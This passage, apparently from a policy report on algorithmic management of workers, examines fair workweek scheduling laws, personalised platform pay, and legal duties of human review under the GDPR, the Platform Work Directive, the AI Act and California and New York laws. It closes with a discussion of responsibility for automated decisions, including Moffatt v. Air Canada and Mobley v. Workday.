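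The study covers only 175 Los Angeles stores, all belonging to large retailers. Kwon has done paid consulting for suppliers to these retailers, though not for the retailers themselves. The study's records show almost no change in clopenings, while a Shift Project survey in the same city found a 32-point fall in the share of workers who had worked one in the past month. The records are probably the better evidence for these seven chains, because they don't depend on memory and the survey included few covered workers.

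Elsewhere, the effects of fair workweek laws depend heavily on the city. Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez (2026), in *Fair Workweek Laws in the U.S.*, studied five laws using survey answers from 87,123 workers. On average, the share of workers who got two weeks' notice of their schedules rose by 13 percentage points. Changes to shift times and "clopenings", in which a worker closes one night and opens the next morning, became less common, but cancellations did not. Harvard Kennedy School reports that the share with two weeks' notice rose by 25 points in New York City and by 5 in Philadelphia. The researchers credit New York's larger gain to its strong enforcement and high penalties. In Chicago, late changes and cancellations became slightly more common, and workers lost a few hours.

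Other studies also found unwanted effects. One linked four of the laws to a 9-point rise in part-time work, though it had to assume that people work in the city where they live. In Oregon, total employment did not change, but some estimates show men gaining jobs and hours while women lost them. Schneider and Harknett conclude that nobody has shown decisively that the laws reduce work overall, though particular groups may still lose jobs or hours.

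Breaking fair workweek laws can be expensive. In December 2025, New York City announced a $38.9 million settlement with Starbucks over its scheduling practices. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers’ and managers’ experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement*, firms in Seattle were most likely to keep complying if their scheduling and payroll systems checked the rules automatically, since those checks stayed in place when managers left.

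### Pay that changes with each job

On a delivery platform, an algorithm can adjust a worker's pay as well as her hours. It offers a courier a fee for a trip, records whether she accepts, and uses her answers to predict the lowest fee she will take next time. If the platform receives *v* for an order and the courier accepts a fee of *w* with probability *A(w)*, the most profitable fee maximises

**(*v* − *w*) × *A(w)***

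Suppose a platform receives €9 per order. One courier will accept €4 because she needs the money today, and another refuses anything below €6. If the platform must offer both the same fee, it pays €6, because it makes €6 from two orders at that fee and only €5 from one order at €4. If it can estimate what each courier will accept, it pays one €4 and the other €6, and makes €8. The courier who could least afford to refuse then earns €2 less per order, and she may never learn what the other was offered.

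Platforms can reply, as Uber did about its fares in Sydney, that higher rates bring out more drivers when customers need them. This is a good reason to raise the fee for everyone nearby, but not to offer two couriers different fees for the same trip. A platform can keep the benefit and prevent the harm by calculating fees from distance, time and current demand, without data on the individual courier. In its October order, the FTC asks companies about pay based on such data as well as prices.

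The invented chain faces a small version of the problem when it offers a bonus for covering a sick colleague's shift. Its software should offer the same bonus to everyone qualified to work it, even if the software could predict who would accept a smaller one.

### Writing the limits into the rota

The invented chain first requires its software to publish rotas 14 days ahead. This costs money because earlier forecasts are less accurate. In the earlier Saturday-evening example, shortages and idle time cost about €76. If forecasting two weeks ahead raises the standard deviation from 4 staff-hours to 5, that cost rises to about €95. With 14 such busy periods a week, the longer notice costs each store about €270 a week, or less than 0.3% of its €100,000 weekly margin.

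Next, the chain puts a price on late cancellations. Let *P* be the probability that the store will turn out to need an hour of work it is thinking of cancelling. If the store keeps the hour, it wastes €15 when nobody needs it. If the store cancels, it loses €45 when somebody does, and it pays the worker *c* either way. Cancelling is cheaper for the store when

**45*P* + *c* < 15(1 − *P*), or *P* < (15 − *c*) / 60**

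| Pay for a cancelled hour | When the software cancels |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Chance of needing the hour is below 25% |
| Half pay, €7.50 | Chance is below 12.5% |
| Full pay, €15 | Never |

Half pay for a cancelled shift, as in Los Angeles, still lets the store save money by cancelling on very quiet days. Full pay removes that saving, and the worker keeps her wages even when the software correctly predicted an empty store. The chain has to actually pay her, because if it only adds a penalty to the optimiser's calculation, the software will cancel fewer shifts but workers who lose one will get nothing.

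A guaranteed minimum of weekly hours stops the chain from cutting shifts before it publishes the rota. Suppose a store needs 800 staff-hours in a normal week and 700 in a quiet one. If it guarantees everyone 20 hours, it can employ at most 35 people. A store that already has 45 employees would have to provide 900 hours, so the chain should get down to 35 gradually by not replacing people who leave. Students and others who want fewer hours can choose a lower minimum.

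The chain's full set of limits could look like this:

| What the limit covers | Rule |
|---|---|
| Notice | Rota published 14 days before the week starts |
| Weekly hours | At least 20 for every worker who wants them |
| Rest | At least 11 hours between shifts |
| Split shifts | Only if the worker asks for them |
| Cancellation after publication | Full pay for the lost hours |
| Change of time after publication | An extra hour's pay, and the worker may refuse |
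| Extra shifts | Same offer to all qualified staff; refusing doesn't affect later rotas |
| Promotions, deliveries and visits | Head office fixes the dates 21 days ahead |

The last rule applies to people rather than software, but without it the chain's head office would disrupt published rotas, as happened at the women's clothing chain.

Sometimes no rota can satisfy every rule, for example when flu keeps a third of the staff at home. The chain should decide in advance what to compromise on, and in what order. It could first close a till and accept longer queues, then raise the bonus for staff who volunteer to work, then shorten the opening hours, and reduce workers' rest only if those steps aren't enough.

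### Why not ask managers to check instead?

A minimum-rest rule in the chain's optimiser would prevent every shift that leaves a worker with too little rest, provided the software has the right shift times. The chain could instead tell store managers to look for unfair shifts. Suppose 2% of its 5,000 weekly shifts, or 100, would break the rule. If managers catch 60% of them, 40 remain each week, or about 2,000 a year.

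Managers also find these problems hard to fix because changing one shift often disrupts other shifts, whereas the optimiser can check every rule for everyone at once. And managers may have reasons not to look for the problems. At Gap, a store that exceeded its budget for staff hours appeared in red in an email to the whole district, so a manager who protected a worker's shift risked having her store flagged.

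Gap's experience with its two company-wide rules supports building limits into the software. The company changed its scheduling system so that managers could not enter on-call shifts, and the practice ended at once. It relied on managers to give workers two weeks' notice of their schedules, which took longer to become routine, and three stores whose managers kept changing rarely complied. The rules also differed in difficulty, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits what happened in Seattle and Los Angeles.

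A manager who must pay for cancelling a shift may evade the limit by pressing the worker to say she asked for the day off. The chain can check for this by having someone outside the store call 50 workers a month whose records show a voluntary change. It should also watch whether, under the limits, total hours fall or women lose hours to men, as some estimates suggest happened in Oregon.

No rule can anticipate every worker's situation. A cashier whose mother has just gone into hospital may need her shifts moved even though the rota satisfies every limit, and she needs a manager with the time and authority to move them. When the optimiser handles the limits on rest, notice and hours, managers have fewer shifts to check and more time for cases like hers.

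## Meeting the legal duty to have a person review a decision

The invented grocery chain can choose whether a person checks the price of pasta sauce, but the law requires a person to take part in some decisions about people. Some of these laws apply only when software decides alone, others when its output is the main factor in the decision, and others to every decision of a certain kind, such as a dismissal. A firm therefore has to find out how its managers use the software in practice before it can tell which duties it has.

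### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Dismissing a worker clearly has such an effect, but the article doesn't cover raising the price of sauce for every customer, because that isn't a decision about a particular person.

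A firm may still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because a worker who fears for her job isn't free to refuse. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person may give their side, contest the decision and demand that someone at the firm intervene.

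She may also ask how the software reached its result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, since few people could understand it.

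Most disputes are about the word "solely", because Article 22 doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. In *Crediting Humans*, a study of lending decisions, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) write that the restriction has led firms to add people as a formality. They cite critics who argue that this lets a firm avoid the rule even if its reviewer approves decisions without considering them.

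Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. Under the guidelines, a firm can't avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but later rulings have been consistent with them.

### When a score is already the decision

One of these rulings concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score for how likely she was to repay. When she asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it outlined how it calculated scores but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

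In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The German court that referred the case said a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which hadn't refused her, or from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

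Suppose the invented chain buys a reliability score for each worker from a vendor, and managers dismiss 97 of the 100 workers with the lowest scores. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the score may already be the decision, even though a manager signs every dismissal letter. If managers read the workers' files, talk to them and dismiss only 30, that conclusion is much harder to reach. The court did not say what percentage counts as strong reliance.

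Züger and colleagues read the judgment as covering any process in which a person merely accepts the software's recommendation. That reading is sensible, but part of the court's reasoning depended on the case involving two separate companies. A firm that runs its own scoring software can explain the score itself, so the gap that worried the court doesn't arise in the same way.

### What the Amsterdam court asked about Uber's reviewers

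In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. It said staff at its Kraków office had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

Uber had not shown the appeal court what qualifications or knowledge those staff had, and the staff had not heard the drivers before deciding. The court concluded that the staff's part was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

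The court also treated Uber's automated allocation of rides and calculation of fares as decisions that significantly affect drivers. In Ola's case, it took the same view of the fraud scores and earnings profiles used to allocate work. The companies had to explain the main factors behind these decisions and couldn't refuse simply by calling those factors trade secrets.

Employers should keep evidence of their reviews. For every dismissal, the invented chain should record who reviewed it, what she read, whether she spoke to the worker, and why she agreed or disagreed with the software. It should also keep the results of its tests with planted errors. These records can count against the chain. If a log shows that one manager approved all 400 proposals, with a median time of eight seconds, a worker's lawyer could use it to argue that she did not properly review them.

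The rulings on ride allocation might extend to shifts. One cancelled shift is unlikely to count as a significant effect, but software that decides how much a part-timer earns each week is more like Uber's system. Courts in other EU countries don't have to follow an Amsterdam court.

### Couriers and other platform workers

For the most serious decisions, the EU's Platform Work Directive avoids the argument about whether a decision was "solely" automated. However good the software is, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm.

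The directive covers digital labour platforms. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* lists four conditions a business must meet to be one: it provides a service at least partly at a distance by electronic means, it does so at a customer's request, organising people's paid work is an essential part of the service, and it uses automated monitoring or decision-making. The directive would not cover the invented chain's cashiers, but it would cover a courier platform that delivered the chain's groceries.

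Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) describes platforms' duties. They need enough staff with the competence and authority to override automated decisions, and may not punish them for doing so. At least every two years, a platform must work with workers' representatives to evaluate the effects of its automated decisions. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or of breaches of workers' rights, it must fix the system or stop using it. Most of these rights also apply to people who are genuinely self-employed, so a platform can't avoid them by proving that its workers aren't employees.

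A worker may ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and the platform must give her a named person to contact. For a suspension, a refused payment or another serious decision, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, it has two weeks to reply in writing. If the decision breached her rights, it has two weeks to correct the decision, or must compensate her if correction is impossible.

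Even with those deadlines, a courier suspended by mistake could be without work for almost a month if the two periods run one after the other. A platform that wants to protect its couriers should therefore have someone hear a courier's side before it suspends the account, unless safety is at urgent risk.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by late November. Eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on a count by EUobserver, adds Lithuania and lists Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia among the countries that already had some of the rules.

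The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until her country has passed a law to implement it. A suspended courier in Germany has to rely on the GDPR and existing German law for now. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and Germany was fined €34 million in 2025 for its delay over another directive, on whistle-blowers. Some governments may be waiting in the hope of weaker rules, since employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of this one.

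### Employers outside the platform economy

For ordinary employers, the next European duties come from the AI Act. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk employment systems to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI that selects job applicants, influences promotion or dismissal, monitors and evaluates workers, or allocates tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits.

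The vendor must design such a system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work. Anyone seriously affected by a decision may ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

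Under the AI Act, a firm could let high-risk software act and report without a person approving each decision, provided that its overseers can detect problems and intervene. The Platform Work Directive's rule on suspensions instead regulates who makes the decision.

Scheduling software may or may not fall under the AI Act's rules for systems that allocate work by behaviour or traits. If the invented chain's optimiser assigns shifts by contracted hours, availability and ability to work a till, the chain has a good argument that it doesn't allocate work that way. If the optimiser gives the best-paid Sunday shifts to the cashiers who scan fastest, that argument fails. Social Europe notes that the Act also leaves out management software that doesn't meet its definition of AI, and that a system can comply with the GDPR while imposing unfair schedules or unreasonable targets.

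The Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act could fill part of this gap. The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU’s push* (2026) reports that a consultation with unions and employers ran until 28 September and covered transparency in automated decisions and limits on excessive monitoring. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for jobs, hoped the Commission would adopt a proposal in early December. There was no sign of one by 4 December. Even after a proposal, the European Parliament and national governments would have to agree on a text before employers had any new duty.

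### Discipline and dismissal in California

California's narrower law came after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, in October 2025. According to the National Law Review, SB 7 would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, evaluations and job assignments. It would have protected independent contractors as well as employees and, in most cases, required employers to notify people before using the software.

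The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) reprints Newsom's reasons for vetoing the No Robo Bosses Act. He agreed that unregulated software could harm workers, but he objected that the bill did not address specific misuses and would make firms send notices about "even the most innocuous tools". He also opposed restricting employers' use of customer ratings, which he thought could help them reward good work. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) adds that he thought forthcoming privacy regulations would partly cover some of these uses.

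Newsom signed the successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision.

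When the employer tells the worker about a decision that relied primarily on software, it must also give her a separate written notice. The notice must state that the employer relied on software, that a person corroborated the result, whom the worker can contact, and that the employer may not retaliate. She may then ask for a meaningful description of her own data that the system used.

Suppose attendance software at a Californian store flags a cashier as unreliable after four late arrivals, and the manager plans to dismiss her mainly because of that flag. A careful reviewer would check the clock records, ask the cashier what happened, and perhaps find that the store had moved two of the shifts without telling her. The reviewer would then have to reject the output as misleading.

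The law doesn't clearly require the reviewer to look beyond the data the software used. An earlier version called for an "independent investigation", but the final text lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with that same data. If the time clock is wrong, a reviewer who only rechecks the clock records will confirm the mistake. An employer that wants the review to catch errors should require at least one source that the software didn't use, such as a conversation with the worker.

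A coalition of business groups that included the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, arguing in the committee's analysis that it would regulate low-risk software, raise costs, expose even the smallest firms to lawsuits, and discourage tools that could reduce bias. The coalition was objecting to the June version, which also protected contractors and banned some uses of predictions about workers' behaviour. The legislature later removed both provisions, but the Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents software companies, still opposed the bill in late August.

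The final law addresses the complaint about low-risk software fairly well, because its review and notice duties apply only to discipline and dismissal. The complaint about small firms is stronger, because the law has no minimum number of employees and, as the National Law Review notes, doesn't define "primarily relies". Once someone shows that the employer used such a system to discipline a worker, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A small shop without good records could lose even if its manager thought carefully about the case.

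The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes two hours and costs $80, skipping it saves money whenever the chance of a penalty is below 16%. This leaves out lawyers' fees and punitive damages, which can far exceed the penalty. The law gives workers no separate right to sue, so its effect will depend heavily on enforcement by the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Employees may still try to bring claims under another California statute.

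California's privacy rules on automated decisions take effect for existing users earlier, on 1 January 2027, and SB 947 leaves them in place. They apply to businesses that are large enough to fall under the state's Consumer Privacy Act and use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters such as hiring, pay, work assignments or dismissal. The business must give notice before it uses the technology and, on request, explain how the technology reached a result. People may opt out, with exceptions, including when they can appeal to someone with the authority to overturn the decision.

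These rules also define what human involvement takes a decision outside their scope. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who only clicks "approve" on a list of names would fail the second condition.

### How a nominal reviewer can remove a duty

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, shows what can happen when a firm's own account of its decisions determines whether a law applies. The law requires firms that use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotion to get an independent bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance. It doesn't require human review.

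The city's rules require an audit only if the firm relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A firm that gives the software's score and a manager's interview rating 50% each can argue that it does not need an audit, because neither outweighs the other.

The software's real influence may be much larger than the 50% weight it has on paper. Suppose the manager sees the score before the interview, and her rating is based half on her own judgement and half on the score. The software then determines 50% + (50% × 50%), or 75%, of the result.

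*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes how 155 student investigators searched for the required documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, less than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each firm decides for itself whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to publish that decision. The 18 audit reports would mean 30% compliance if 60 of the employers used covered tools, but 6% if 300 did.

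Weak enforcement probably contributed too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer agency had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The evidence shows that outsiders can't detect when firms add nominal reviewers to escape the law, but it doesn't prove that firms have done so.

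A rule that covers only "solely" automated decisions creates the same incentive. A firm can meet its duties to explain and reconsider automated decisions, or it can pay somebody to approve them and argue that the duties don't apply. The second option is often cheaper, but it may improve few decisions, for the same reasons that reviewers miss errors. The Amsterdam ruling makes this option riskier, but only for firms whose workers go to court.

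SB 947's second level narrows this loophole. If a nominal reviewer signs a dismissal that the software proposed, the employer has still relied primarily on the software and must corroborate the decision and give notice. This second level probably matters more than the outright ban. Supporters of the bill cited a survey in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers and 20% of those let it decide alone. If those figures are right, 12% of all managers let AI decide alone, while 48% used it but kept some part in the decision.

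The Platform Work Directive goes furthest because its rule on suspensions depends on what happens to the worker, so a platform can't avoid the rule by describing its software as an adviser. The platform could still appoint a person who approves everything the software recommends, so the requirement that staff have the competence and authority to override it matters as much as the requirement that a human decide.

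### Hours that shrink without a dismissal

Rules on discipline and dismissal don't cover most of what scheduling software does. Suppose it cuts a cashier at the invented chain from 25 hours a week to 10. At €15 an hour, she loses €225 of her €375 weekly pay, but nobody has dismissed her. If the store were in California, SB 947 would require review or notice only if the cut counted as discipline, a term the law doesn't define. The law also bans using software to break labour laws, but that would help her only if the rota broke one.

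The same problem arises with bonuses. The committee's analysis describes a company whose cameras wrongly penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost their bonuses as a result. Whether SB 947 would cover this depends on whether withholding a bonus counts as a disciplinary decision.

California's privacy rules mention the assignment of work, but a firm doesn't have to let workers opt out of such decisions if it uses the technology only to assign work and the technology works as intended without unlawful discrimination. Fair workweek laws regulate notice and late schedule changes, and most don't give a worker the right to have a person review how many hours she gets.

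The law shouldn't require a person to review every shift, because managers would rush through the reviews. But if dismissal requires a review and cutting hours doesn't, an employer can reduce someone's hours until she leaves.

The invented chain closes this gap with its own rule. If a worker's hours fall by more than a quarter for four weeks and she didn't ask for the cut, a manager from outside her store talks to her and decides whether to restore her hours. If the chain has 2,250 workers and this happens to 1% of them each month, that is about 23 cases a month. At half an hour each, the reviews take less than 12 hours in total.

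### The rules compared

| Rule | What triggers it | What the person must do | What the affected person may demand | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Intervene, with the authority and competence to change the result | Human intervention, a chance to give her side and contest the decision, and an explanation | Since May 2018 |
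| Platform Work Directive | Automated monitoring or decisions at a digital labour platform | Decide on every restriction, suspension or termination; override wrong decisions | An explanation and a named contact; written reasons for serious decisions; a reply to a review request within two weeks | National laws due by 2 December 2026; most are late |
| AI Act, employment systems | High-risk AI for hiring, promotion, dismissal, evaluation, or allocating tasks by behaviour or traits | Oversee the system and be able to disregard, reverse or stop it | Notice, and an explanation of the AI's part in a decision that seriously affects her | 2 December 2027 |
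| Quality Jobs Act | Not settled; the consultation covered algorithmic management | Not settled | Not settled | No sign of a proposal by 4 December 2026 |
| California, SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal of an employee that relies solely or primarily on software | Corroborate the decision; software may never be the sole basis | A written notice, a contact person and a description of her own data | 1 July 2027 |
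| California privacy rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about hiring, pay, assigned work or dismissal | To take a decision outside the rules: understand the output, analyse it with other information, and have authority to change the result | Notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or an appeal to a person, with exceptions | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
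| New York City, Local Law 144 | A tool that alone or predominantly determines who passes screening for a job or promotion | No human review required; an independent auditor tests the tool for bias | Notice ten business days before use, and information about the data | Enforced since July 2023 |

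## Settling who answers when an automated decision does harm

The most common worry among managers in the OECD's survey was that it was unclear who was accountable when an algorithm's decision went wrong. A legal duty to review decisions doesn't settle this, because the person who approved a decision may not be the right one to blame or to pay for the harm. The question is difficult partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

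### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a supplier's file gives the wrong pack size for a new brand of coffee, so the grocery chain's software prices each packet €2 too high, and 300 customers buy one. The chain had checked the file against the supplier's invoice, but the invoice contained the same mistake.

| Meaning | Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | What led to the harm? | The supplier's file, the software, and the chain's decision to rely on both |
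| Blame | Who acted wrongly, and could have known better? | Perhaps somebody at the supplier; nobody at the chain |
| Compensation | Who must make up the loss? | The chain, which took the money and can try to recover its costs from the supplier |
| Explanation | Who must say what happened and why? | The chain, because the customers dealt with it |

The chain should refund €600 even though none of its staff did anything wrong. If it first looked for someone to blame, the customers might wait months for their money.

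Distinctions like these are common in philosophy and law. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) starts from a list of kinds of responsibility by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and adds active responsibility, the duty to see that a system doesn't harm people. This duty exists before anything goes wrong, and a firm assigns it when it decides who checks the supplier's file.

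### Whether learning software leaves nobody to blame

The philosophical dispute is mostly about blame. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can do harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

He starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so she controls it and is responsible for the result. For example, a householder is responsible if a candle burns the house down in normal use, but the candle's maker is responsible if it explodes.

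Software that keeps learning doesn't fit this arrangement, because its behaviour depends on what happens after it is sold. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, and software that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias rejects having an expert check every output, because if an expert were always available, nobody would need the machine. He also thinks society can't do without these systems, so it has to accept the gap in responsibility.

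One reply is that somebody chose to use the software. A firm doesn't have to foresee a particular error to be responsible for accepting a known number of them. Statistics therefore matter, although Matthias says they don't help, because knowing how often lifts perform well doesn't rule out a particular failure. If the invented chain's tests show that 2% of its prices are wrong and it launches anyway, it has knowingly accepted 600 wrong prices a week. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make the same point about a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They are less sure about blaming the car's developers, who have less power over that decision.

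Accepting some errors isn't always wrong. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone took reasonable care. They would accept learning systems too, if the systems' makers reduced the risk as far as technology allows, both overall and for each person affected. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves engineers to decide how much risk is reasonable. For a similar reason, courts that judge medical negligence have moved away from relying only on the opinions of other doctors. At the invented chain, the pricing team should not decide alone how many customers the chain may overcharge.

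Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the gap in blame that Matthias described is one of four. The other three are that people who use software may be unable to explain its results to each other, public agencies may be unable to explain them to citizens, and designers or users may not see preventing harm as their job. These gaps have different remedies. Paying victims without proof of fault matters a great deal to them, but it closes none of the gaps. Making the software easier to understand helps people explain its results, but an explanation after the event doesn't show that anybody could have prevented the harm.

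The gap in blame also existed before machine learning. In any large organisation, a decision can pass through so many people that none of them did enough wrong to deserve much blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

Matthias is partly right. A firm can test carefully, keep the risk low and still hurt someone in a way nobody could have foreseen, and then nobody is to blame. But he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and his argument is much weaker for compensation, because a firm that profits from software can owe its victims money without having done wrong, as the coffee example shows. A shop will probably face the problem of many hands more often than an unforeseeable error, and it can reduce that problem by naming in advance who is responsible for each decision.

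### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems, and the press coverage of them. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame someone who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but the moral version protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a description of a talk by Elish from EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

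The invented chain's price reviewer could easily end up in this position. Before she could see the supplier's invoice, she missed 70% of the roughly 120 errors among her cases each week, so about 84 wrong prices reached the shelves. If a customer complains about one of them, the log shows that she approved it, and her manager can call it human error. But once the chain had measured her catch rate, it knew that dozens of errors would get past her every week. Whoever decided that this catch rate was good enough is to blame for a typical miss.

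Züger and colleagues write that people in the loop should not have to assume liability unless they have the means to influence the outcome. The chain can turn this into a condition. A person answers for a decision only if she had:

- the knowledge to recognise the error
- the time to look for it
- the authority to stop the decision without being punished for it

Planting errors for reviewers to find helps to apply the condition fairly. If most trained reviewers miss the same kind of error in the same circumstances, the fault is in the design of the review.

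A reviewer who has the invoice, enough time and the power to refuse is to blame if she approves prices without reading them. If she lacked one of the three, the next question is whether the person who should have provided it is to blame. An executive who sends a store manager 400 cancellations a day to review can't defend herself by saying she didn't know how long each one takes, because finding out was part of her job.

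### Air Canada and its chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But it also linked to a page on the site that said the airline didn't give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused his claim.

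In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay him the fare difference of C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

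The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, without identifying any employee at fault. Because the claim was for negligence, the ruling doesn't make a firm liable for every wrong answer. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence. The case also didn't concern software that sets prices, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada said it would comply with the ruling.

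### Whether the vendor answers too

Air Canada was the deployer, the business that used the software. A case in California concerns whether a software maker can also be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that employers rejected him every time. He sued Workday, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

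In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true and decide whether the case could go on. American anti-discrimination laws apply to an employer and to "any agent" of the employer. Lin held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers give it a traditional part of their job, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley's allegations made this plausible, including that he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

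It made no difference to Lin that software, rather than a person, rejected the applicants. She asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly built its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool wouldn't know, so they could not be guilty of intentional discrimination. It seemed that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

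The ruling has limits. Lin distinguished software that takes part in the decision from software that only applies the employer's criteria. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, she also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Lin has not yet decided whether a class action will go ahead, although the same article says it will.

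In June 2026, the judge let claims under California law proceed but dismissed one alleging that Workday was liable because it uses the disputed procedures in its own hiring, HR Dive reports. In July, Workday failed to get permission for an immediate appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The applicants now want to sue as a class. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, their main argument is that Workday used the same screening system for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether it disadvantages certain groups. In its reply of 10 November, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions, and that a court would have to judge for each job whether it acted as the employer's agent. It also asked Lin to break up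 a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, because for most of them there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that the software discriminated or that Workday is liable.

Workday also says that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on a disputed feature (112 had and nearly 500 had not). This proves little, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Comparing rejection rates by age would be much more informative, but Bot Mutiny reports that the data the applicants obtained don't include age.

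The applicants had trouble getting other evidence too. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a May 2026 order that let Workday withhold its bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The applicants also failed to show that Workday controlled its customers' records on job applicants. An employer that buys such software therefore can't count on the vendor's tests to prove that its hiring was fair, and may itself hold the only records that could.

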